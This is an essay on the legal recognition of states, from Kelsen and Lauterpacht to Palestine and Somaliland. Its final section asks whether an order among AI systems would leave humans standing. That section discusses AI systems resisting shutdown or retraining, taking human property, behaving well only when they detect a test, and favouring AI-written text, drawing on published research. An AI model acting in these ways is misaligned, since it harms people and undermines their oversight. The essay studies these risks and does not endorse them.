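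Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, accepted that a state could exist for one government and not for another, and held that nothing exists absolutely in law. Similarly, a marriage can be valid in one country and void in another. Lauterpacht blamed this relativity on the lack of an international authority that could decide for everybody, and pointed out that under the declaratory theory, too, governments will disagree about whether a state exists. That is true, but under the declaratory theory one of them is mistaken and a tribunal can say which, whereas under the pure constitutive theory both are right.

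A second objection is that an unrecognised state would have no duties. Lauterpacht answered that governments seldom exploit this supposed freedom, if only for fear of retaliation. They may also hold an unrecognised community to rules that everyone accepts and that they obey themselves. If it refuses to be dealt with on the basis of law, he thought, others may suppress it "as a physical evil". He also played down the danger to the community itself, because traditional law let a state invade even a recognised neighbour once it had declared war, so recognition had never given much protection. This point was already out of date, as Lauterpacht partly acknowledged, because most states had renounced war as an instrument of policy in 1928. Recognised states now had a right not to be invaded, so a community lost more by going unrecognised.

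The Austrian-born jurist Josef Kunz (1950) dismissed this as "merely a political prediction: things will not be so bad" in *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's "Recognition in International Law"*.

The English jurist John Fischer Williams remarked that the first state in history, whether in Egypt, Mesopotamia or China, must have arisen by its own strength, since no other state existed to recognise it. A constitutivist can reply that the founders of a club do not elect one another either, and that the theory concerns later states. This is a fair answer, but a constitutivist who gives it concedes that a community can be a legal person without recognition, and it does not explain why later states need recognition.

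Kelsen had once mocked the idea that a new state could help create itself by signing a treaty of recognition, comparing it to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own pigtail. By 1941 he had changed his mind. He now argued that a new state first proclaims itself, which makes it a legal person for itself, and then exchanges recognition with other states. This account is open to a similar objection, since the new state still helps create itself.

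The last objection is that C's legal existence would depend on policy interests such as ports and oil. In defence of discretion, governments have sometimes used it well. In 1823, for example, Britain would recognise Brazil only if Brazil gave up the slave trade. Lauterpacht rejected even conditions of this kind, because they had nothing to do with whether Brazil was a state. He thought the objection was sound, but that it counted against governments' freedom to give or refuse recognition as they pleased, not against the old theory's claim that recognition created rights.

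### Kelsen on legal facts

Kelsen (1941) began *Recognition in International Law* by distinguishing two acts that are both called recognition. In political recognition, a government declares that it is willing to have relations with a new state, which it is free to do or not. In legal recognition, a government establishes that a community meets international law's conditions for statehood.

Kelsen thought that the second act had to be constitutive. As Kunz summarises the argument, law deals only with facts that a competent authority has established by a legal procedure. A court punishes for murder only people whom it has found to have committed it, and until it makes that finding, what they did has no legal consequences. Somebody must likewise establish that C has an independent government in control of a territory. International law has no court with general power to do this, so it leaves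 the task to each existing state, for its own relations with C.

The argument explains well why recognition matters in practice, but it is weaker as an account of when C acquires rights. People can say that a court made a mistake in convicting an innocent man only because the facts do not depend on the verdict. Kelsen held that premature recognition was unlawful, but if A's finding makes C a state for A, it is hard to see what A has got wrong. He could answer that some other authority, such as the parent state, has found the opposite, but then A and the parent state would each be a judge in its own cause.

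Kelsen's theory also gave C little help, since he held that states have the power to recognise but not the duty.

### Lauterpacht's duty to recognise

Lauterpacht accepted Kelsen's point that someone must decide, but added that whoever decides acts as an organ of international law. A government considering C's claim is in the position of a judge, so it may not consult its own interests. If C has an independent government, effective authority and a reasonably defined territory, the government must recognise it. Recognition is then declaratory of the facts and constitutive of the rights. Lauterpacht considered C's degree of civilisation, religion and political system irrelevant, and wrote that international law no longer distinguished between civilised and uncivilised states.

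He attacked the declaratory theory for assuming that it is easy to see whether a state exists. Saying that an entity is a state if it "exists" does little to settle hard cases. In 1894 a Mr Hicky, formerly the director of a commercial journal in Paris, proclaimed a state on an island seven hundred miles off Brazil and applied through Switzerland to join the Universal Postal Union. Vatican City covers about a hundred acres, and most of its residents live there because of their jobs. Manchukuo had ministers and a flag but took its orders from Japan.

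But Finland's case, which Lauterpacht cites in support of his view, seems to weaken it, since the League's jurists looked at the facts and disagreed with the governments that had recognised Finland.

Lauterpacht drew his evidence for a duty to recognise mostly from British and American state papers. George Canning, for example, had asked Spain whether any government had ever maintained that a de facto government could never become entitled to recognition, however much time passed. Lauterpacht also argued from the rule against recognising a rebel province too soon. Applying that rule requires conditions for when recognition becomes lawful, and he doubted that the conditions for when it becomes due could be different.

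Kunz, who like Lauterpacht had learned much of his theory from Kelsen, called the duty to recognise a falsification of the existing law. He pointed out that a citizen may have a right to vote without a duty to vote, and can still commit an offence by voting illegally. He also had fresh evidence from May 1948, when the United States recognised Israel within hours of its declaration of independence, while Britain refused on the ground that Israel did not meet the basic criteria. When Syria complained of American haste, the American delegate replied that no country on earth could question his government's sovereignty in such a matter. Kunz seems to have been right that, in practice, governments did not behave like judges when deciding on recognition.

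The theory also has an internal difficulty, because Lauterpacht says that existing states owe recognition to the new community. If a community is owed recognition, it already has at least one right before it is recognised, so its rights cannot begin with recognition. He partly admits this when he writes that, before recognition, a community has such rights as others have conceded to it or as it can claim under "compelling rules of humanity and justice". He adds in a footnote, sounding closer to Vitoria's natural law than to Oppenheim's positivism, that human beings do not lose their fundamental rights by acting together.

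### Chen's case for the declaratory theory

Chen held that C had rights because it actually governed a territory and its people. A government that recognized C acknowledged this fact, and could not later withdraw that acknowledgement or make it conditional. Recognition also announced that the government was willing to have political relations with C, which it could stop doing whenever it liked.

Chen's best argument concerns civil wars. Nineteenth-century law gave rebels who controlled territory and fought by the rules many of the rights of a state at war. They could blockade ports, and foreign governments had to respect the decisions of their prize courts. On the constitutive theory, rebels who win lose these rights at the moment of victory and have to wait for recognition to get others. It would be odd if foreign governments had to respect the rebels' courts while their opponent might still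 defeat them, but not once it had given up. A constitutivist can answer that the rebels' rights also depended on recognition, of a different kind, but Chen denied that as well.

He also argued that new states no longer came from outside the law. By the twentieth century nearly everyone lived in an existing state, and he could not see why people should lose the protection of international law because they had reorganised themselves into a new one.

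Chen believed that the declaratory theory needed a law above the states, and he called natural law its natural ally. Yet he also listed many positivists who held the theory, including W. E. Hall, and governments had already shown that the theory did not need natural law when they wrote the theory into a treaty.

### Montevideo and the Badinter Commission

In December 1933, at Montevideo, the American republics signed a convention on the rights and duties of states. Its first article lists the criteria of statehood that lawyers still use, such as a defined territory and a government. Article 3 begins, "The political existence of the state is independent of recognition by the other states." Under the rest of that article, a state may defend its integrity and independence, make its own laws and organise its courts even before it is recognised. Article 6 provides that recognition merely signifies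 that one state accepts the personality of another, and that it is unconditional and irrevocable.

Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention of 1933 conflicts with Oppenheim's theory because it gives unrecognised states a right to defend themselves, and in his theory they had no rights at all. A constitutivist could accept the article's claim that a state's "political existence" is independent of recognition by reading the phrase narrowly, since Oppenheim never denied that unrecognised states existed politically. Haiti, which the United States had refused to recognise for fifty-eight years, signed the convention while American marines were still occupying the country.

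The convention bound only the American states that ratified it, but the view spread, and *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* describes the declaratory theory as dominant today. In 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the European Community asked a commission of judges under the French jurist Robert Badinter for legal advice. The commission held in its first opinion, that November, that a state's existence or disappearance is a question of fact and that the effects of recognition are purely declaratory.

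The Community's governments then behaved as though recognition had important consequences. In December they published conditions for it, including democracy, minority rights and respect for existing frontiers. The following month the commission advised that Macedonia met the conditions and that Croatia's protection of minorities still fell short. Four days later the Community recognised Croatia. It did not recognise Macedonia, because Greece objected to the name. In April it recognised Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose government was losing control of much of the country.

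### Western Sahara

The doctrine that land without a recognised state was open to occupation lasted, at least formally, until 1975. As Spain prepared to leave Western Sahara, which Morocco and Mauritania both claimed, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the territory had belonged to nobody when Spain colonised it in 1884.

The court said that the land had not been ownerless. The inhabitants were nomads, but they had social and political organisation and chiefs who could represent them. According to the court, the practice of the time was not to treat such land as ownerless, and colonial powers had generally acquired it through agreements with local rulers. The court was right about the agreements, but Oppenheim and Westlake had denied that they transferred sovereignty, and Max Huber had refused to call them treaties as late as 1928. The court relied on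 what colonial agents did and passed over what the leading jurists said about it, so it described nineteenth-century law as rather more favourable to local peoples than the textbooks of the time did.

The court also found that some of the tribes had ties of allegiance to the sultan of Morocco, but none that could override the people's right to decide their own future. Within weeks Morocco sent about 350,000 civilians across the border, and Spain agreed to hand over the administration. The Sahrawis have still not had their vote. In October 2025 the Security Council backed negotiations based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty.

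### People who are not states

Human rights treaties gave individuals rights under international law, which Oppenheim had said they could not have. His Belgian merchant, robbed by officials in Chile, depended entirely on Belgium. Today he could take a complaint to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights after trying the Chilean courts, even if Belgium took no interest. Since 1998, anyone who claims that a party to the European Convention on Human Rights has violated their rights under it has been able to apply directly to its court. Applicants don't need a nationality, whereas before 1914 people without one had no claim at all.

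Peoples gained standing through self-determination, the right to choose their own political status. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. It thereby rejected the idea, which had lasted from Vitoria to the League of Nations, that some peoples needed guardians until they were fit to govern themselves. The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Spain and Portugal.

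Self-determination also changed the tests for statehood, helping some claims and defeating others. When Guinea-Bissau declared independence in 1973, Portugal still held the main towns, but dozens of governments recognised the new state at once. The white minority government that declared Rhodesia independent in 1965 controlled the country for more than a decade, but the Security Council told all states not to recognise it, and no state did. The modern declaratory theory therefore no longer rests on facts alone. Effective government counts for less if it denies a people its rights. Chen had already argued that a wrongdoer could not turn a breach of the law into a source of rights.

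Outside the colonies the right is much narrower. The UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples says that they have a right to self-determination, but that nothing in it authorises breaking up existing states. Canada, which Deskaheh had gone to Geneva to complain about, was one of four countries that voted against the declaration, though it later supported it.

Peremptory norms are rules that states may not contract out of. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if it conflicts with one, and the usual examples are the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. If Spain and Portugal now agreed to revive the slave trade between themselves, the agreement would be void. Neither state could exempt itself by refusing to consent, as Marshall allowed in *The Antelope*, because a peremptory norm needs acceptance only by the international community of states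 "as a whole", which the drafters took to mean a very large majority. The convention also makes void any treaty that a state obtains by unlawful force, but this rule came too late to help Korea.

It took longer to settle who could complain. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, including its policy of apartheid. In 1966 the International Court rejected the case by its president's casting vote, because the two states had no legal interest of their own in the matter. Four years later it said that some obligations, such as those against genocide and slavery, are the concern of all states. In 2022 it allowed the Gambia to sue Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, although none of the victims was Gambian. Myanmar does not accept most Rohingya as citizens, and Oppenheim had found no rule against maltreating people without a nationality.

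### Natural law again, or another grant?

There is a good case that this revived natural law. The human rights covenants of 1966 say that rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person", which is close to saying that states acknowledge these rights and do not create them, as in the declaratory theory of recognition. The Universal Declaration of 1948 gives everyone a right to recognition everywhere as a person before the law. Judge Kōtarō Tanaka, dissenting in the South West Africa case, argued that human rights exist independently of the will of states and that such law may be called natural law. If consent is the only source of law, it is also hard to explain why there are rules that two consenting states cannot set aside.

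A positivist will reply that states took every one of these steps. They drafted the covenants and chose which courts to accept. When the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention, and people in Russia lost the right to apply to the court in Strasbourg over anything that happened from that September on. Even the definition of a peremptory norm refers to what states accept, and it allows a later peremptory norm to replace an earlier one.

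In 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that the covenant has no exit clause, so North Korea could leave only if all the other parties agreed. The committee that supervises the covenant added that the rights belong to the people living in the territory. This gives natural lawyers most of what they want, because no single government could take the North Koreans' rights away, but positivists can reply that, on the Secretary-General's view, all the governments together could do so.

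The two accounts therefore give the same answer in nearly every case likely to reach a court. But if states generally came to accept slavery again, a positivist would have to say that it had become lawful, and a natural lawyer would deny it. This is unlikely, but Marshall decided such a case in 1825. The positivist account seems plainly better for the right to bring a complaint, as distinct from the right complained of, because nobody had an inherent right to apply to Strasbourg.

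### What recognition still creates

In *Recognition of States in International Law*, Kilibarda (2024) argues that the old debate asked an unhelpful question. He asks instead whether state B has to treat C as a state, or in his terms whether C's statehood is "opposable" to B. Sometimes a particular rule requires this, and recognition is then only declaratory. If both belong to the United Nations, for example, the Charter obliges B to treat C as a state whatever B thinks of it, and a people's right to self-determination may have a similar effect. But he finds no general rule that makes a new state opposable to everyone. If no special rule applies, B may choose whether to have legal relations with C, and recognition is constitutive between the two.

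His example is Bangladesh, which broke away from Pakistan in 1971. He says that Pakistan could no longer deny its statehood some time before recognising it. The dates fit only if membership of bodies other than the UN itself counts, because Bangladesh joined the World Health Organization in 1972 but did not join the UN until September 1974, seven months after Pakistan recognised it. Israel is a clearer case, because it has been a UN member since 1949 and the members that refuse to recognise it still owe it what the Charter requires.

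Kilibarda thinks that some special rule applies in most cases today. Where none does, his theory leads to the same result for B as in 1905, and C cannot demand its ships back. This result depends on his premise, also that of the *Lotus* judgment, that a state is free unless a rule binds it. Crawford and other supporters of the declaratory view would say that a general rule attaches rights to statehood itself. Neither Montevideo nor Badinter quite proves that all states have accepted such a rule. Kilibarda is surely right, though, that governments which profess the declaratory theory still treat recognition as theirs to give.

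Palestine and Somaliland show how little recognition can depend on control of territory. In July 2025 the British government said it would recognise Palestine in September unless Israel agreed to a ceasefire in Gaza and took other steps towards peace. The condition concerned Israel's conduct, not whether Palestine was a state. About forty members of the House of Lords, several of them prominent lawyers, objected that Palestine did not meet the Montevideo criteria, and a minister answered that recognition was a political judgement. Britain, Canada, Australia and Portugal recognised Palestine on 21 September and France did so the next day, bringing the total to more than 150 of the UN's 193 members. Israel still controlled Palestine's borders and occupied much of its territory.

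Recognition of Palestine by three-quarters of the world's states did not bring it full UN membership, which requires a recommendation from the Security Council. The United States had vetoed such a recommendation in April 2024. Palestine did join the International Criminal Court in 2015, and in 2021 the court's judges held that it was a state party for the court's purposes, without deciding whether it was a state for any other purpose. Kilibarda's approach accounts for this well, because it allows a community to be a state under one treaty while its general status remains in dispute.

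Somaliland was a British protectorate and then, for five days in 1960, an independent state, before it united with the rest of Somalia. It broke away in 1991 and has since had its own government, army, currency and elections, though it lost control of part of the east in 2023. For thirty-four years no UN member recognised it. By Lauterpacht's tests, existing states probably had a duty to recognise it for much of that time, because Somalia had no realistic prospect of governing it again.

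On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland. Somalia called the recognition an attack on its sovereignty, and the African Union, which fears that one secession will encourage others, rejected it. Under the pure constitutive theory, Somaliland became a legal person that day in relation to Israel alone, although its government controlled the same territory as before.

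Recognition still affects the people who live in a territory whose statehood is disputed. Kosovo, which Serbia does not recognise and which is not in the UN, joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 2009 because enough of their members voted to admit it. Somaliland belonged to neither when Israel recognised it, and could not borrow from them in its own name.

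## Would a legal order built on consent among AI systems leave humans any standing of their own?

The jurists and the people they left outside the family of nations were all human. AI systems might one day own property, trade and run services on such a scale that most of the important agreements would be between them. If they settled their dealings by consent, as Oppenheim thought the states of Europe had done, humans might be in a position like that of Siam, or of the villagers in the Congo.

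The worry rests on three premises:

1. Powerful AI systems come to regulate their dealings with one another by agreement.
2. In the legal order they create, only the members' agreement gives anyone rights.
3. Humans are not members, or the members admit them at their own discretion.

If all three are true, the only rights humans have in that order are those its members choose to grant. The members might grant generous rights, but they could revoke them without breaking any law. Humans might also keep rights under their own states' laws, as the Cherokee had rights under Cherokee law, but the members would have no legal duty to respect those rights.

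No such order exists, and there are reasons to doubt each premise. An invented case shows what would follow if they were all true.

### Five members and two landowners

Suppose five AI systems run a region's electricity, payments, freight, farming and water, and have agreed on rules for property, contracts and disputes. Ruth and Daniel own neighbouring fields. The payments system has agreed to represent Ruth, one of its customers, but none of the systems represents Daniel. The electricity system needs land for a substation, so it takes both fields without paying for them.

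Under the rules Oppenheim described, the claim belongs to the payments system rather than to Ruth, because the electricity system has injured a person under the payments system's protection. The payments system can demand the field back, settle for money, or drop the matter in return for cheaper electricity. Any compensation goes to the payments system, just as the Congo Free State paid Britain after hanging Stokes. If the payments system took Ruth's field itself, it would wrong no other member unless it had promised the others that it would treat its customers decently.

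Daniel is in the position of a stateless person before 1914. The electricity system has broken no rule by taking his field, because it owed him nothing. The order might still have a rule about fields like his in case the freight system wanted the same one, for example that the first member to occupy such land and notify the others may keep it. If Daniel had signed the field away for a month's groceries, the electricity system could show the signed paper to the freight system as evidence that it got there first, but Daniel could not use it to claim the groceries.

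He could ask the water system to represent him. That would put him in Ruth's position, which is better, but the water system could refuse or demand something in return.

He could also try to become a member. Suppose he and ten thousand neighbours form a cooperative that holds land, keeps its promises and settles quarrels among its own people. Oppenheim would ask whether the cooperative could follow the members' rules, whether it accepted them, and whether the members agreed to admit it. One of the rules might be that a member must answer any claim within a second. The five AI systems could do this easily, but the cooperative would have to hire an AI system to answer for it. Even then, no member would have a duty to admit it. If only the freight and farming systems admitted it, the cooperative would be a legal person for those two members and not for the other three.

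The declaratory theory would help the cooperative, which would have rights as soon as it actually functioned as an independent community. It would not help Daniel as an individual, because it was a theory about states.

### Humans decide first

At present, humans are the members of the legal order and AI systems are possible applicants. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are objects of the law, like cars and dogs, wherever the law has ruled on the matter. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes against granting them legal personhood. When an AI system causes harm, courts look for a person responsible, such as the manufacturer or owner.

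Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal person. Companies are fictional persons, which the law creates and can dissolve. Human beings are natural persons, who exist before any legal act and whose rights rest on facts about their nature, such as their dignity. Companies are thus legal persons in roughly the way states are under Oppenheim's constitutive theory, and human beings in roughly the way states are under Chen's declaratory theory. If a legislature gave AI systems the status of companies, it could also take that status away.

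Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. One argument for doing so is convenience. If a driverless car were a legal person, an injured pedestrian could sue it. But the manufacturer might then escape liability, and the car would probably own nothing to pay damages with. The other argument is that some AI systems might deserve recognition for their own sake. Chesterman finds no evidence yet that any of them is conscious, but does not rule out that some could be in the future. The question may eventually become "not whether we recognize AI under law, but whether they will recognize us".

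If AI systems had to decide whom to recognise, they would need a test. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three necessary conditions for personhood: agency, theory of mind (the ability to form beliefs about what others believe and want) and self-awareness. He found the evidence on the language models of the time mixed, and knew of no test of whether a model could reflect on its own goals and change them. Ruth and Daniel would meet all three conditions, but a newborn baby would not. Vitoria dealt with a similar difficulty by asking whether a child could suffer a wrong rather than whether it could reason.

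Members of a legal order also tend to choose tests that suit their purposes. Westlake's test was whether a people's government could protect Europeans living under it. Five AI systems would have more use for a test of reliability and speed than for a test of self-awareness.

Humans have an advantage that the Congolese and the Cherokee lacked, because they can write the terms on which AI systems first hold property or make contracts. If an order among AI systems grew out of existing human law, humans could also claim to be its original members, and Oppenheim did not require original members to show who had recognised them.

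But the side that sets the terms can change. The Marathas could set terms for Portugal in 1779, but that did not protect them from defeat by a British army about forty years later.

### Losing control of the law without being excluded from it

Human control of the law could weaken even if AI systems never formed a separate legal order. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal behaviour. Legal norms apply to persons, AI systems are not legal persons, and the threat of punishment does not motivate them. Nineteenth-century jurists had a similar problem with the unrecognised state, which in strict theory had no legal duties.

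This seems overstated as a point about legal concepts. A dog is not a legal person either, and the law makes its owner pay when it bites someone. The practical point is stronger, because owner liability requires an owner whom a court can find and who can control the animal. Veitch discusses AI agents that run on decentralised networks and manage their own funds. A court may have nobody in particular to hold responsible for such an agent.

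Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI systems to use, write and enforce law as well as be subject to it. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023. The AI company Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, and Kolt points out that five employees and several Claude models are among its authors. An AI system that helps write the rules it must follow could make them lenient.

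Rules might also change faster than people could learn them, or require precautions that only a machine could take. Kolt calls the result legal disempowerment. Ruth and Daniel might still own their fields and have the right to sue, but they could not follow the court's reasoning. The argument from consent does not address this danger, since nobody in this case has refused to recognise them.

### Would AI systems make law by agreement?

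Language models can settle on a shared convention without being told to. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five turns, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

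When choosing between only two letters, an agent with no memory picked each about equally often, but groups of such agents settled on one letter much more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues traced this group preference to how agents reacted to their first few successes and failures.

They also tested how hard it was to change a convention once everyone followed it, by adding agents that always used the other letter. The proportion of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

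The convention is closer to custom between states than to a treaty, since nobody proposed or expressly accepted it. The result about group preferences is a little worrying. If it also held for more serious rules, one could test five AI systems separately, find that each treated people fairly, and still not know what customs they would develop together.

But choosing a letter is a very easy problem, because every agent gained from matching and none had a reason to care which letter the group chose or to break the convention once it existed. Governments, by contrast, needed law about neutral cargoes because the captor and the merchant wanted opposite things. The game also had no property, complaints or outsiders, and each group consisted of copies of a single model. Ashery and colleagues leave more realistic social norms, and groups that include humans, to later work.

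Real AI systems may also be too similar for their agreement to mean much. Kolt expects the AI agents that do legal work to rely on a handful of underlying models. If the five members in the example all ran on the same model, their agreement would be more like an arrangement between departments of one government than a treaty. Daniel's prospects would then depend on how that model behaved and who controlled it. And if one member were much stronger than the other four, it might not need their agreement.

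### Values that do not depend on agreement

The members of an order may believe that some acts are wrong whether or not they have agreed to a rule against them. Suppose the companies that built the five AI systems had trained them never to take a person's livelihood. Daniel's field would be safe even though the members' agreement did not mention him, and he would not have to offer anything in return. The training would serve some of the purposes that Vitoria expected natural law to serve.

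Hart thought in a working legal system at least some people treat the rules as standards for judging conduct and do not merely predict when they will be punished. Kolt thinks it would be very desirable for AI systems to take this attitude to law but doubts that anyone knows how to ensure it. An AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test would look the same in that test as one that treats the law as a standard.

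Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in February 2026 that every AI model's constitution could be required to begin with the same section, which would override the rest. Kolt suggests using such a section to require obedience to law. The section could also require respect for people whom no AI system represents, and humans could impose it now without AI systems' consent.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) give some evidence about how AI agents treat outsiders. They divided 64 agents into two groups that had no meaning beyond their labels. Each agent then split points between two others by choosing one of thirteen options, with the even-handed ones in the middle. When only one recipient was from their own group, agents tended to favour that recipient. This favouritism disappeared when the agents were told that the other group was entirely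 human.

Wang and colleagues think the models had absorbed a norm of fairness towards humans, which works only when the agent believes it is dealing with a human. They found that favouritism could return when an agent was unsure whether it was. If they are right, such a norm would protect Daniel without any agreement, but only if the AI system recognised him as human. He might struggle to prove that he was human if he dealt with it only through software.

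The points in the experiment were worth nothing, though, and the agents may just have given the answer their training had made acceptable. That makes it hard to infer what an AI system would do with a field it needed.

Trained values also differ from natural law in that they can be changed. Vitoria thought that the Spaniards could not change the law that protected the Indians, but a developer can change a model's values by retraining it, and an AI system that trained its own successors could do the same to them. A strict positivist would add that such values are only the members' morality, like the Christian morality that Oppenheim recommended for dealings with outsiders.

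The comparison with Oppenheim's Christian governments may be too pessimistic. Those governments had strong interests in ignoring the morality they professed, and nobody could directly examine or adjust their motives. Developers can examine and adjust the motives of AI systems to some extent, though not yet reliably.

### AI systems that act for people

The five AI systems might have no interests of their own and simply act for human owners. Computer programs already make trades and contracts for the people and companies that use them. Chesterman explains that the law treats the programs' acts as those of their users, so no new kind of legal person is necessary. The agreement among the five systems would then be an agreement among their owners, and humans would be members of the legal order.

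This would be a good answer for the owners, but Ruth is only a customer, and Daniel is not even a customer. If AI systems did most of the negotiating, people's standing in practice would depend on whether they had one working for them and how good it was.

Some evidence suggests that people without AI help could be at a disadvantage. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used one description by a human and others by language models for each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed five models each pair of descriptions in both orders and asked which product to buy, which paper to include in a review or which film to choose.

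When GPT-4 wrote the AI description, the models chose the product it described 89 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges. For papers the figures were 78 and 61 per cent, and for films 70 and 58 per cent. With descriptions by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was smaller for papers and disappeared for films. The human figures are rough because they come from only thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item.

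The models did not seem to favour their own work in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and estimated that models preferred their own descriptions to those of other models by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time.

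So the experiment found a shared preference for a style of writing, and people can get that style by paying for an AI model to write for them. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax", which would fall hardest on people who could not afford it. They also consider a more speculative future in which AI-run businesses deal increasingly with one another and gradually push humans out of the market.

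This experiment was very different from a legal order, since the models were choosing between descriptions of the same item to recommend a purchase, and nobody gained or lost a right. The models were also much weaker than the AI systems of late 2026. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that humans could lose out in dealings among AI systems without any rule against them.

### Would AI systems still need humans?

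Even AI systems that cared nothing for people might respect human property if they gained more from cooperating than from taking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that humans should make such cooperation possible by giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs.

The argument starts from the present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. Suppose the system's goals overlap with the company's by only 40 per cent. The company will want to shut it down or retrain it if it can get a system whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI system could not then achieve its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives humans a further reason to act quickly, so each side does best by disabling the other first.

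The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. In each cell, the first number is what humans get and the second is what the AI system gets.

| | AI system stays peaceful | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system stays peaceful, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning applies to the AI system. If both attack, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

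Threatening the AI system with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also think that a right not to be shut down would fail on its own. Humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would harm one side roughly as much as it helped the other. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would not help either, because after a serious breach there would be nobody left to sue.

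Ordinary contracts are different because both parties gain from them. For example, humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Suppose such future trade is worth 5 to each side as long as both stay peaceful. Each side then gets 8 from peace, while a side that attacks a peaceful partner gets only 4. Staying peaceful is now the better choice for a side that expects the other to do the same, but some trust is still necessary because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking.

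In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that companies and nation-states already have such rights, although neither is human. They argue that trade gives companies and countries a reason not to fight and could do the same for AI systems and humans.

The argument depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may remain better at some tasks, and that even if they do not, they may keep a comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 units of research or 10 of nursing care, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 5 of care. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only a fifth of a unit. If the AI system gives the person 1 unit of research for each unit of care, both are better off.

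This is correct as economics, but it only compares trading with leaving each other alone. An AI system strong enough to ignore human law could also take the person's land and use it for something else. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If the AI system can run another copy of itself cheaply, it will not pay a nurse more than the copy would cost, which may be less than the nurse needs to buy food.

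The history of trade also gives reason for caution. British merchants had traded profitably in China for generations when Britain went to war in 1839 and forced China to give them better terms. The powers that traded with Korea did not need it to remain a state to keep the trade.

Kolt raises a different objection, that AI systems with legal rights might use those rights to shape the law against human interests, as companies sometimes do. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not prevent every catastrophe. They would also impose duties on AI systems, but only once those systems have something to lose.

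If they are right, humans would be safe as long as peace was worth more to AI systems than conquest. In the table, trade must be worth more to the AI system than 1, the payoff it would get from attacking a peaceful partner. This might protect people very well for a long time, but it would not give them standing of their own.

### Hume and Gauthier on the weak

David Hume considered a very similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and that they could have no property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

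Hume reached this result without supposing that rights come from consent. He thought that people adopt rules of justice because the rules are useful to them when goods are scarce, people are only moderately generous, and each can harm the others. Someone who could take whatever he liked from the imagined creatures, at no risk, would gain nothing by respecting their property. If Hume is right, AI systems could owe no duties of justice to people who were weak enough, even if the systems had never agreed on anything.

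Hume thought humans really were in this position towards animals. He said that Europeans' superiority over the American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in it too, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even humanity. His wording suggests they were mistaken, since the Indians could and did resist. He also mentioned women, whom men in many countries had the strength to keep in a kind of slavery. He thought women could usually break up the men's confederacy by winning individual men over. Daniel might do something similar if he could persuade the freight system to take his side.

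David Gauthier based a theory of morality on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that self-interested people have reason to accept limits on their conduct if everybody gains, and to keep to those limits with others who will do the same. He also ruled out bargains based on threats by requiring that, before people bargain, none of them improve their own position by making another's worse.

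This last rule would stop the electricity system from seizing Daniel's field and then offering to sell it back. But Gauthier thought people have a reason to accept the rule only if they expect to benefit from cooperating with one another. He conceded that a stronger party may do best by coercing a weaker one, and that his theory then gives the stronger party no reason to refrain. Animals fall outside his morality, and so do people with severe congenital disabilities.

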